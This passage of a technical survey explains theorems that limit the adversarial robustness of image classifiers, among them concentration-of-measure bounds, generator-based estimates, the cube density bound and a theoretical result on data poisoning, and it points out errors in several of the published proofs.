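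The gap does not prove that someone could build a classifier 26 times as robust. Part of it probably arises because the proof gives a loose bound, as Fawzi and colleagues suggest. The limit also applies to every way of labelling the images, including useless ones. A classifier with flat boundaries in latent space might come close to the limit and still be unable to tell a 3 from an 8.

Measurement errors are unlikely to explain the gap, because errors in both the attack and the smoothness estimate would make it look too small. The attack doesn't always find the nearest change of label, so the true distances may be smaller than those in the table. The researchers estimated smoothness by sampling 100 latent vectors and searching around each for the largest change in the image. If the search missed the largest change, the true limit is higher than the one in the table.

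### The argument from human vision

Fawzi and colleagues' theorem applies to every classifier, including human vision. They conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images.

The limits for their own generators, 10% and 36% of an image's length, are large enough to be consistent with human robustness. They expected a conflict only if generators of more complex images used much larger latent spaces. The argument also depends on its premise about people, which experiments on human viewers have since tested. It concerns the length of a perturbation, not how noticeable it is.

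A separate result gives reason to doubt that natural images come from a smooth generator. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved that a generator of this kind needs a large Lipschitz constant if the data form separate clusters. Suppose two clusters lie a distance D apart and each contains 49% of the images. The generator must map two sets of measure 0.49 in Gaussian space to these clusters. By the Gaussian inequality, the two sets are at most 0.05 apart, because expanding either one by more than that leaves less than 0.49 uncovered. The generator has to stretch this gap to at least D, so L must be at least 20D. A perturbation of length 2L is then at least 40 times the distance between the clusters, which makes the theorem almost uninformative.

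This considerably weakens the case for inevitability. If cats and dogs form well-separated clusters, a single generator for both must change steeply somewhere between them, so its worst-case L is large even if it changes slowly within each cluster.

### Densities from a generator

A generator can also be used to estimate how densely images are packed. This bears on a different theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, whose limit on robustness weakens as a class's density bound U rises. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, worked out how to get densities from a GAN. The generator maps a tiny cube of latent space to a tiny patch of images, so the density at an image is the density of its latent vector divided by the factor by which the patch has grown:

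p(g(z)) = p(z) / √det(JᵀJ),

where J is the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent number. Images are dense where the generator stretches latent space little. The smoothness condition limits the stretch in the single worst direction, whereas the density depends on the stretch in all of them.

Krusinga and colleagues computed this for images from DCGANs with 100 latent numbers, and trained a second network to estimate the density of any image. Among the MNIST digits, the densest images were all 1s, even when the training data contained no 1s. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs even gave MNIST digits higher densities than most of the photographs. Their explanation is that images of 1s are mostly black and closely alike, so they sit near many other images in pixel space. The densest region is so small that it contains very little of the total probability.

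Mahloujifar and colleagues credit this work with an upper bound on the density and with concentration inequalities derived from it, and Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, group it with other attempts to estimate concentration from generators. But the earlier work itself contains no such bound or inequality and does not discuss adversarial examples. Its densities also can't be inserted directly into the theorem. A generator with 100 latent numbers puts all its images on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has no volume in a cube of 3,072 dimensions, so U, the maximum density relative to the uniform distribution, is infinite. Even if U were finite, a few unusual images, such as plain 1s, would determine it.

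### One generator for each class

In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues dealt with the steep region between classes by using a conditional GAN, which takes the class as an extra input and so acts as a separate generator for each class. No generator has to cover the gap between a 3 and an 8. On MNIST, a single GAN for all digits had an estimated Lipschitz constant of 27. Among the digits 0 to 4, the conditional GAN's estimates were about 10 for the digit 4 and about 8 for most of the others.

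Using a constant of 27, Zhang and colleagues found the earlier theorem vacuous for perturbations shorter than 3. This is true of the theorem's simplified formula, but the sum itself still implies that at least 18% of the digits are within a distance of 3 of a change of label.

Their own theorem uses the error-region definition. It also asks for smoothness only locally, within a distance r of the latent vector, and lets it fail with a small probability δ. If a classifier errs on a share αᵢ of class i, the proof applies the Gaussian inequality to the latent vectors behind those errors. The adversarial risk within the class is then at least

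Φ(Φ⁻¹(αᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ.

For a 5% error rate and a perturbation as long as Lᵢ, at most about 74% of the class can be safe. The overall limit is looser when all of a classifier's errors are in one class, because small error regions grow the most in proportion to their size. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a stricter limit for classifiers that err at some minimum rate in every class. Their published figures match this limit.

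They tested it on digits from a conditional GAN and on ten classes of photographs from BigGAN, a generator trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They also trained the classifiers on generated images, so the generator described the data exactly. The table compares the share of images classified correctly under attack by the best robustly trained networks with the limit on that share. The minimum error rates were 1.5% for the digits and 15% for the photographs, close to the best networks' error rates without an attack.

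| Length of perturbation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated digits: limit | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Generated digits: best network | 94.8% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| Generated photographs: limit | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| Generated photographs: best network | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

For a classifier with a 15% error rate on the photographs, a perturbation of length 3 lowers the theorem's limit on accuracy by only 5 points, from 85% to 80%. The best network loses more than 50 points. Concentration in latent space, as this theorem measures it, therefore explains very little of the networks' vulnerability.

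The true limit may be even higher. To estimate each Lipschitz constant, Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 latent vectors, compared each with 2,000 random neighbours, and took nearly the largest rate of change. They acknowledge that this method underestimates the constant. In 100 or more dimensions, a random direction is almost never close to the steepest one, for the same reason that a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is almost never near a pole.

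A loose theorem could also produce such a gap, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a lower bound on the best possible robustness. They searched for errors only among generated images, and found far fewer within the allowed distance than an unrestricted attack did. On the photographs, robustness to this restricted search came close to the theoretical limit. A hypothetical classifier could make the same errors as the trained network on generated images and be right about every other input. It would be as robust to unrestricted attacks as the trained network is to restricted ones, so the best possible robustness is at least that high. This argument relies on the search finding most of the errors, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a hard optimisation problem, and nobody knows how to train such a classifier. They conclude that the inevitability results do not apply to real images, though they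 showed this only for images from two GANs.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps, have since become standard generators. They may not fit the assumption of a smooth map, since Salmona and colleagues found in experiments that they avoid the trade-off between smoothness and separate clusters. Deriving this kind of limit for them would require a new estimate of how quickly their images change with the noise.

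Researchers have also used generators to establish how robust a classifier is, rather than how robust it could be. *GREAT Score* (2023) uses a classifier's average confidence margin on images generated from Gaussian latent vectors to derive a lower bound on its average robustness on the generator's images. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) turns the generator itself into a classifier by choosing the class under which an image is most likely. Its theoretical analysis finds that an optimal diffusion model can be completely robust to the usual kinds of attack. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) proves that such classifiers have a bounded Lipschitz constant, which guarantees some robustness around any image they classify with confidence. Smoothness in a classifier therefore increases robustness, while smoothness in a generator reduces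 it by bringing every image closer to a change of label.

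## 2018: any classifier with errors in a concentrated space

The limits for spheres and smooth generators both rely on exact isoperimetric inequalities, which are known for only a few spaces. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that an approximate inequality is enough, because any bound on how fast sets expand implies a limit on robustness. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for many more spaces, using tools that range from differential geometry to martingale theory.

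### A proof without special geometry

The definitions of adversarial risk and the concentration function already give a limit for any classifier with error region E:

adversarial risk = μ(E_ε) ≥ h(clean error, ε).

That is the whole proof, and it uses nothing about the classifier or the shape of the space.

Books on concentration usually bound the expansion only of sets with measure at least one half, and a useful classifier errs much less often than that. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore apply the bound twice. Let β(ε) be 1 − h(1/2, ε), the largest share of the space that can stay uncovered when a set of measure one half expands by ε. Suppose the clean error is greater than β(ε₁), and call an input safe if it is farther than ε₁ from every error. If at least half of all inputs were safe, expanding the set of safe inputs by ε₁ would leave at most β(ε₁) of the space uncovered. The error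 region is larger than that, so some error would lie within ε₁ of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of safe. More than half of all inputs are therefore within ε₁ of an error, and expanding this majority by a further ε₂ leaves at most β(ε₂) of the space uncovered.

The argument also works if E contains only one especially serious kind of error, provided that kind is common enough.

### Lévy families and the √n budget

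The sizes of ε₁ and ε₂ depend on how quickly β falls. In a normal Lévy family, which is a sequence of spaces with one for each dimension n,

β(ε) ≤ k₁e^(−k₂ε²n),

where the constants k₁ and k₂ are the same for every n. Distances are usually scaled here so that two random points are about 1 apart. Let γ be the share of inputs that the attacker is willing to miss. Setting the right-hand side equal first to the clean error and then to γ gives a total distance of

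[√ln(k₁/clean error) + √ln(k₁/γ)] / √(k₂n).

(The published theorem puts both logarithms under a single root, which gives a smaller distance than its proof supports.)

The perturbation needed is thus of order 1/√n as a fraction of the typical distance between inputs. If distance is the number of entries that differ, typical distances grow like n, and the attacker needs to change on the order of √n entries. The clean error has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. Even a classifier whose error rate falls like 1/n is vulnerable to perturbations of order √(n ln n).

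Spheres, Gaussian vectors, cubes and solid balls form normal Lévy families under Euclidean distance. So do rotation matrices under a suitable distance, and random orderings of n items when the distance is the number of positions where two orderings differ. The most flexible example is a product distribution, in which each coordinate is drawn independently and the coordinates need not be numbers or have the same distribution. The distance is again the number of coordinates that differ, called the Hamming distance.

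For product distributions, Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality that Michel Talagrand published in 1995:

μ(A_b) ≥ 1 − e^(−b²/n)/μ(A).

If inputs have 784 coordinates and the classifier's clean error is 1%, the result implies that an attacker can turn at least half of all inputs into misclassified ones by changing at most 65 coordinates, each by any amount.

### Flipping bits on the Boolean cube

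The simplest product distribution is the uniform distribution on the Boolean cube, the set of all strings of n bits. For this distribution, the same three researchers (Diochnos and colleagues) roughly halved the figure of 65 by using an exact isoperimetric inequality that Lawrence Harper proved in 1966. Harper showed that the sets that expand least are Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones.

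The number of ones in a random string is approximately normal, with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. For n = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, the mean is 392 and the standard deviation is 14. A Hamming ball that contains 1% of all strings consists of those with at least 33 fewer ones than average, because 2.33 × 14 is about 33. A string with an average number of ones enters this ball when an attacker changes 33 ones to zeros. Half of all strings are therefore within about 33 flips of an error, whichever 1% the classifier gets wrong, and 99% of strings are within about 65. In general,

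flips ≈ (√n/2) × [Φ⁻¹(adversarial risk) − Φ⁻¹(clean error)].

The formula is exact only in the limit of large n, but Diochnos and colleagues found that it closely matches direct calculations for strings of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits. They also proved a looser bound that holds for every n. For 784 bits, this bound gives 43 flips instead of 33.

Whether 33 flips is a small perturbation depends on which bits are flipped. It is 4% of the bits, and 8% of the 392 bits in which two random strings typically differ. If the string is a black-and-white picture of a digit, 33 scattered flips look like specks of dust, and a person can still read the digit. But an attacker who chooses the pixels could use all 33 flips to draw two strokes, each 3 pixels wide and 5 or 6 long, that close the loops of a 3 and make it an 8, which changes the true label. Under the error-region definition, the theorem guarantees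 that the classifier mislabels the new picture, but not that the picture still shows the original digit.

The perturbation also looks larger in ℓ2 distance, since every flip changes a pixel by its full range. Its length is √33, or about 5.7, which gives the same mean squared error per pixel as shifting every pixel by 52 steps out of 255. In longer strings, the attack needs to flip a smaller fraction of the bits. For 150,528 bits, the number of entries in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, about 450 flips are enough, or 0.3% of the total.

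These results describe how an attacker magnifies errors that a classifier already makes. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) identifies a separate obstacle on the same cube, the amount of training data needed. It studies rules that label a string positive when certain bits are all 1. If the attacker can flip somewhat more than log n bits, still far fewer than √n, no algorithm can learn these rules robustly from a number of random examples that grows only polynomially with n.

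The rough reason is that a random string satisfies a rule about k bits with probability 2^(−k), so if k is large compared with log n, the training set almost certainly contains no positive example. The learner then can't tell which bits matter, yet flipping about k/2 bits makes a typical string positive. The true rule has no errors, and a learner that can ask for the labels of strings it chooses will find it exactly. Random examples are enough against an attacker limited to a constant multiple of log n flips.

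### Dohmatob's "no free lunch" theorem

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, treated each class separately and started from a different assumption. The name "no free lunch" comes from a smaller example that Tsipras and colleagues had analyzed earlier that year. In it, one feature agrees with the label 70% of the time, and many others are each very weakly correlated with it. A classifier can reach almost perfect accuracy by averaging the weak features, but an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this problem has at most 2.3% accuracy under attack.

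To cover many distributions at once, Dohmatob assumes a transportation-cost inequality. If μ is the distribution of inputs in a class, then for every other distribution ν,

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2 KL(ν‖μ)).

The left side is a version of the Wasserstein distance that uses the root-mean-square distance moved instead of the average. KL(ν‖μ) is the relative entropy, which measures how strongly ν reweights the points of μ and does not depend on how far apart they are. The inequality therefore means that any mild reweighting of the class can also be achieved by moving its members a short distance.

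This limits a classifier's robustness. Let ν be the distribution of the class members that the classifier gets wrong. If they make up a share p of the class, the relative entropy is ln(1/p). The entire class can then be moved into the error region with a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2 ln(1/p)). Each input must move at least the distance to its nearest error, so the mean of those distances has the same bound. With a 1% error rate, the mean is at most 3.03σ.

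A second application of the inequality shows how many inputs remain safe. Let q be the share of the class that is farther than ε from every error. Turning the distribution of the errors into that of the safe inputs means moving every point by more than ε. One way to do it is to go through the distribution of the whole class, so

ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/p)) + σ√(2 ln(1/q)).

Solving for q shows that the safe share shrinks rapidly once ε exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/p)). At twice that distance, accuracy under attack is no higher than the original error rate. For a 1% error rate, at least half of the class is vulnerable at 4.2σ and at least 99% at 6.1σ. If the class is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, the exact inequality gives 2.33σ and 4.65σ, so the distances from the general bound are less than twice as large.

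Dohmatob calls σ the natural noise level of the class. For a Gaussian class, σ is the standard deviation in the direction where the class varies most. Any imperfect classifier is then vulnerable to perturbations a few times this standard deviation. The limit is therefore loose for data that vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, as digits do.

The assumption holds for several large families of distributions:

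- Log-concave densities, if the logarithm of the density curves downward at least as sharply as that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Small departures are allowed, but if a density differs from a log-concave one by a factor that varies up to tenfold, Dohmatob's σ grows tenfold too.
- Uniform distributions on closed surfaces with positive curvature. On a sphere of radius r, σ is about r/√n, which reproduces the bound for the two concentric spheres up to a constant.
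- Images of any such distribution under a map with Lipschitz constant L, which multiplies σ by L. Smooth generators with Gaussian latent vectors are of this kind.

Dohmatob also states a version for ℓ∞ perturbations, in which the change needed to each pixel is smaller by a factor of √n. This version is false in general, because the proof applies an inequality between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lengths in the wrong direction. Consider a Gaussian class with σ = 1 and a classifier that errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. Changing every coordinate by at most ε moves the first by at most ε, so a typical input requires a change of 2.33 in any number of dimensions. The smaller change is enough for classifiers whose errors depend on all the coordinates about equally, such as the one that averages many faint features.

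The experiment on real data also used ℓ∞ perturbations. Dohmatob trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST to 98% accuracy and attacked it with increasing strength. Accuracy fell slowly at first, then collapsed to the level of guessing once the attack passed a threshold. Simulated data that satisfy the assumption gave a curve of the same shape. Dohmatob took this as a sign that MNIST may be concentrated too, but conceded that it would take many more experiments to establish.

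The resemblance is weak evidence, because any fragile network would produce a similar curve whatever the distribution of the data. Testing a limit on every classifier requires the most robust classifiers available, such as the adversarially trained network that Gilmer and colleagues compared with an ordinary one.

### Do images meet the assumptions?

All of these theorems require the classifier to make some errors, as every practical image classifier does. Mahloujifar et al. and Diochnos et al. use the error-region definition, while Dohmatob uses the corrupted-instance definition. The difference hardly matters for changes too small to see.

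The assumption about the distribution is the one least likely to hold for images. In a product distribution, each pixel is independent of its neighbours, so an image made of uniform random bits looks like television static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours.

Log-concavity fails too, at least in pixel space. A log-concave density is at least as high midway between two points as it is at the less likely of the two. If photographs of cats had such a density, the pixel-by-pixel average of any two would be at least as typical as one of the originals. But the average is a double exposure, which is very rare among photographs of cats.

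In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most of the formal results assume simple synthetic distributions that are unrealistic models of actual datasets.

The general theorem may still apply to images, because independence and log-concavity are only convenient ways to guarantee concentration. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that natural spaces are more likely than not to be Lévy families, but their examples are standard mathematical spaces and include no image data. They left whether images are concentrated to future work, and in 2019 several groups began to estimate the concentration function from image samples.

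### Poisoning the training data

Independence is much more plausible for the examples in a training set than for the pixels in an image. A training set of m independent examples is a random point in a product space, where each coordinate is a labelled example and distance is the number of examples replaced. Mahloujifar and colleagues used this to prove that there are poisoning attacks, in which the attacker alters the training data instead of the test input.

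If a learning algorithm always produces the same model from the same data, any undesirable outcome, such as a model that mislabels one particular test image, corresponds to a set of training sets in the product space. If that set has probability δ, Talagrand's inequality implies that an attacker can raise the probability of the outcome to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most √(m ln(1/(δγ))) of the m training examples.

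MNIST has 60,000 training images. If 1% of random training sets of that size produce a model that mislabels the chosen image, an attacker can raise that share to 99% by replacing at most 743 examples. If the number of replacements can vary, the attacker can guarantee the mistake by replacing 372 examples on average. The new examples all have correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

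The attacker has to know the entire training set and find a harmful one close to it, and that search could be astronomically long. The theorem also applies only to mistakes that a random training set would sometimes cause, which the attacker can then make more likely.

### Attacks that run in polynomial time

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, asked whether a defender could rely on nearby errors being computationally hard to find. They proved that a defender can't do so for product distributions under the Hamming distance. If the clean error stays above some constant as the number of coordinates n grows, a polynomial-time attack finds errors for nearly all inputs by changing on the order of √n coordinates. The attacker only needs to query the classifier and the true labels and to draw random inputs.

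Their method adapts an attack on coin-tossing protocols, in which several parties exchange messages to produce a random bit and a cheat tries to bias it by altering only a few of the messages. The same method makes poisoning practical in principle, still with on the order of √m replacements. The attacker decides whether to replace each training example as it arrives, without needing to know the later ones. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extended the polynomial-time attacks to much smaller initial error rates, as low as one over any fixed power of n.

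These results rule out one way of avoiding the existence theorems' conclusion, but only where those theorems apply. They do not cover attacks measured by ℓ2 distance or pixels that depend on one another.

### Quantum classifiers

The concentration argument also applies to classifiers that run on quantum computers and take quantum states as inputs. A pure state of q qubits is a unit vector with 2^q complex entries, so the pure states of 10 qubits lie on a sphere in 2,048 real dimensions. *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations* (2019) concludes that quantum classifiers become more vulnerable as the dimension rises, whether their inputs are raw quantum data or ordinary data encoded as quantum states. A review, *Recent advances for quantum classifiers* (2021), describes this vulnerability as fundamental and independent of the details of the classifier.

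*Robust in Practice* (2020) points out that the extreme form of the result concerns Haar-random states, which are spread uniformly over all possible states. For these, the distance to the nearest adversarial example shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. In applications, however, the inputs are encodings of meaningful examples. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (2023) notes that such encodings occupy only a small part of the space and need not show any concentration of measure. This weakens the theoretical argument, but in the same work adversarial perturbations still fooled quantum classifiers, even on the simple task of telling two kinds of MNIST images apart.

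## September 2018: classifiers on the cube of pixel values

The theorem for concentrated spaces assumes that a classifier makes some errors, so it sets no limit on a classifier that makes none. In September 2018, Shafahi and colleagues published a limit that doesn't require this assumption and applies directly to images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. It depends on how densely each class of images is packed instead of on an error rate.

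They describe each class by a probability density on the cube. The density bound U is the largest value of that density relative to the uniform density. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, the lowest possible value, and a class spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube has U = 1,000. A region of volume v can therefore contain at most a share Uv of the class's probability. They use the corrupted-instance definition, under which an image x from class c has an adversarial example if the classifier gives some image within ε of x any label other than c.

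### How sets expand in a cube

The cube has no single kind of set that expands least at every distance, as the sphere and Gaussian space do. For example, a cube with n = 3,072 dimensions can be cut in half by the value of a single entry or by the average brightness of the image. If each half expands by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, the single-entry half grows to 60% of the cube and the brightness half to 64%. If they expand by 0.5, the single-entry half covers the whole cube and the brightness half only 96%.

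Shafahi and colleagues therefore use an inequality that bounds the expansion without identifying the best shape. For ℓ2 distance,

if vol(A) = Φ(a), then vol(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + √(2π)·ε).

The proof uses the result for Gaussian space. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a vector of independent standard normal numbers gives a uniform random point of the cube, because each coordinate becomes uniform between 0 and 1 and they remain independent. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. The set of Gaussian vectors that map into A has measure Φ(a), so by the Gaussian inequality its expansion by √(2π)·ε has measure at least Φ(a + √(2π)·ε). Every vector in that expansion maps to a point within ε of A, which proves the claim.

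In the terms used for smooth generators, the map is a generator with L = 0.40, although its images look like television static. The inequality does not depend on the number of dimensions n, so a fixed ε gives the same bound in a cube of any dimension, while the typical distance between two points grows like √n.

### The theorem and its exponent

Suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume to class c, which is true of every class except possibly one. The points with other labels then fill at least half of the cube, and expanding that set by ε leaves a volume of at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε) uncovered. By a standard bound on the tail of the normal distribution, this is at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

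An image from class c is safe only if it lies in the uncovered part, where the classifier gives the label c to the image and to everything within ε of it. That part contains at most U times its volume in probability. So a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that the proof gives −πε². The error comes from a tail bound in the appendix, which has e^(−t²) where the normal density requires e^(−t²/2). The project page that Shafahi and colleagues put online in 2018 has the right exponent but leaves ε out of the denominator.

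The published version is false as well as unproved. At ε = 2, it implies that at most 1 × 10⁻¹² of the cube stays uncovered, but a classifier that splits the cube by brightness leaves about 2 × 10⁻¹² uncovered. The corrected inequality is fairly tight, because in the same example either half has to expand by about 0.7 times the distance the inequality gives to cover a given share of the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version of the same form for classes on the unit sphere, with √(π/8)·e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) as the uncovered share. In 3,072 dimensions at ε = 0.1, it gives no guarantee for a class spread evenly over less than about a ten-millionth of the sphere.

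### What the density bound does to the numbers

For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072. If U = 1 and ε = 1, the theorem covers more than 99% of the class, whatever the classifier. Two random points of the cube are typically about 22.6 apart, so a perturbation of size ε is about 4% of that distance.

But a class with U = 1 consists of static. A slightly less extreme class is uniform on a smaller cube of side s, so each entry varies over only a range of s. The smaller cube has volume sⁿ, so U = 1/sⁿ. The table gives the theorem's guarantee for such classes at ε = 10, a perturbation that almost anyone would notice in an image of this size.

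| Side of the smaller cube | U | Probability is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 10⁻¹³⁸ |
| 0.91 | 7 × 10¹²⁵ | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.90 | 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ | −213 |

The guarantee drops from near certainty to nothing as the side shrinks from 0.91 to 0.90. For smaller perturbations, it disappears at an even larger side. At ε = 1.7, roughly the length of a change of 8/255 to every entry, the theorem is vacuous once the side falls below 0.996, which removes only about one of the 256 grey levels from each entry's range. Whether the theorem applies to photographs therefore depends almost entirely on U, and photographs are packed far more tightly than this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volumes of several real image classes and found that the bound falls below zero for perturbations of the size that fool actual networks.

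A class can be vulnerable even when the bound is vacuous. Suppose the cube of side 0.90 sits in the middle of the full cube. Stretching it to full size moves a typical point by only 1.6 and gives the class U = 1, so more than 99% of the stretched points lie within 1 of another label. More than 99% of the original points must then lie within about 2.7 of another label, although the theorem gives no useful bound for them even at a distance of 10.

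If the class instead occupies a central cube of side 0.1, a typical point of the full cube is nearly 14 away from it, so a classifier can leave a margin of 10 around the class and still assign much less than half of the full cube's volume to it. The theorem is vacuous at ε = 10 for both classes, but only the second can be robust at that distance. U measures how densely the class is packed but not its shape, which determines how much of the cube lies nearby.

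### Small changes to every pixel, or large changes to a few

The theorem is very weak for the ℓ∞ limits that attackers often work with. A perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε changes no entry by more than ε, so the same formula holds for ℓ∞, but there only values of ε well below 1 are of interest. At ε = 8/255, the formula's lower bound on the probability is about −4, even for U = 1.

The result is weak partly because the tail bound is poor at short distances. Without that bound, the result improves for classes to which the classifier assigns a small share of the cube. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least one must have a share of a thousandth or less. No class of photographs is spread evenly over its share of the cube, but if one were, and its share were exactly a thousandth, at least 23% of the class would be within 8/255 of another label.

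The rest of the weakness is unavoidable, because no general theorem about the cube can guarantee noticeably more at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. A classifier that labels each point by whether a single entry is above or below one half gives each label half of the cube. Expanding one half by 8/255 covers 53.14% of the cube, and the inequality already guarantees 53.13%. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that it is inherently harder to prove that ℓ∞ adversarial examples exist.

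For sparse attacks, which may change a few entries by any amount, they use Talagrand's inequality, as Mahloujifar and colleagues did for product distributions. The probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example within k changed entries is at least

1 − 2U·e^(−k²/n).

With U = 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 entries is enough for 99% of the class. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changing 893 entries, or 0.6% of them, is enough. Sparse changes can also be hard to see. Shafahi and colleagues show a photograph of an ox that a network labels a traffic light after either an ℓ∞ attack or a sparse one. The ℓ∞ attack leaves visible marks in the smooth sky, while the sparse attack's changes are in the grass, where they are hard to notice.

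This bound is even more sensitive to U. For a class on a smaller cube, it is vacuous if the cube's side is below 0.99 and the attacker may rewrite a tenth of the entries. If the side is below 0.37, it is vacuous even when the attacker may rewrite every entry and so reach any label.

A further theorem does not depend on U, so a sharp peak in the density cannot weaken it as it can the main theorem. It requires only that the region where the class can occur has a volume of at least ½·e^(−πε²). Expanding that region by ε makes it at least half of the cube, which is more than the classifier has assigned to the class, so at least one image in the class is within ε of an image with another label. This conclusion is much weaker than the main theorem's, and a classifier with only one vulnerable image per class could still be useful.

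### Digital images

Computers store each entry of an image as one of a limited number of values, usually 256, so the set of possible images is finite. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, derived limits on robustness by counting these images, without assuming anything about the data. A class here is the set of all images that the classifier gives a certain label, and each image counts equally. The limits apply to any class that contains at most half of all possible images.

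Their proof looks at the robust core of a class, the images whose label survives any change to k entries. Expanding the core by k changes cannot lead out of the class. But an inequality for sets of strings, which Harper published in 1999, implies that the expansion is many times larger than the core unless k is small, so the core must be a small part of the class. If r is the share of robust images, then for an image with n entries

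k < 2 + √(½·n·ln(2/r)).

For 3,072 entries and r = 1%, the right-hand side is about 92. If a class contains at most half of all images, changing 92 entries is therefore enough to move more than 99% of its images out of the class. Counted in whole pixels rather than colour values, changing about 54 of the 1,024 is enough.

The number of changes grows like √n, while two random images differ in nearly all of their entries. Changing k entries moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at most √k, since no entry can change by more than 1. The ℓ2 distance needed therefore grows no faster than the fourth root of n, while the distance between two random images grows like √n.

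Dai and Gifford prove that no argument can lower the number of changes shown to be enough by more than a constant factor. Their example is the classifier that separates dark images from bright ones. The total of 3,072 random values has a standard deviation of 16, so half of all dark images need the total to rise by about 11 or more before they count as bright. That takes at least 11 changed entries, and the number also grows like √n. This optimality was one of the three main results of *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*, which Dai and Gifford presented at a machine-learning conference in 2023.

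Another was that finer shades of grey make classifiers less robust in ℓ2 distance. In the brightness example, if every entry is either 0 or 1, moving a typical dark image across the boundary takes about 19 flips, a distance of √19, or 4.4. With 256 levels, an attacker can instead raise about 2,760 entries by one step each, a distance of only 0.21.

For a general classifier, Dai and Gifford prove that changes of distance at most c + 2√n/2ᵇ can move all but a share 2e^(−c²/2) of a class out of that class, where b is the number of bits per entry. The proof goes from the digital image to a random nearby point in the continuous cube, applies a weaker form of the cube inequality there, and returns to the grid. For 3,072 entries and 99% of the class, the distance is 3.7 with 8 bits and 3.3 with unlimited precision. With one bit, the formula is useless, and the best limit is 9.6, which follows from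 the count of changed entries.

These theorems are unconditional because they are about the classifier's regions, not data. Photographs make up a vanishingly small share of the images a classifier labels "cat", and most of the others look like static. Even if 99% of the region is close to its edge, every photograph in it could be in the remaining 1%.

### Ways out

Shafahi and colleagues list several ways a classifier might escape the bounds in their theorems. The obvious one is for U to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which cancels the exponential in the bound. Classes with such a U are localized, and Pal and colleagues later described when localized classes allow a robust classifier.

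In the extreme case, the images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, as a GAN's images do, and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little uniform noise to every pixel thickens the surface, and the theorem can then be applied to the noisy images. This works in principle, but noise of up to 8/255 in either direction only spreads a single image over a cube of side 0.06, while the theorem requires a side of 0.90 even for a perturbation of length 10. The images would have to vary enough to make up the difference.

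A classifier could also answer "don't know" for most of the cube and keep its real labels for small regions around the data. The theorem still holds if "don't know" counts as a label, so an attacker could push images into that region, but the classifier would then refuse to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. A refusal may be nearly as bad for a system that reads road signs, but it could be acceptable for one that filters uploaded pictures, because a person can look at the doubtful ones.

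Compressing images before classifying them reduces the number of dimensions and may increase robustness if U stays about the same and the classifier remains accurate. Nearby adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to compute.

They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, and the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how perturbations are measured. They add that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, so nobody can know the limit for a particular dataset. Even so, they suspect that the limits for complex images are much worse than people would expect, partly because CIFAR-10 photographs proved far easier to attack than digits enlarged to a similar size. But that comparison is between trained networks, and the theorem supports it only if U is low enough for the photographs.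 They did not measure U.

### The correct labelling is a classifier too

The theorem holds for every way of dividing up the cube, including the correct labelling. If cats truly occupy at most half of the cube and the bound for some ε is 99%, then 99% of cat images lie within ε of an image that is not a cat. A classifier that labels the first image a cat and the second not a cat is correct about both.

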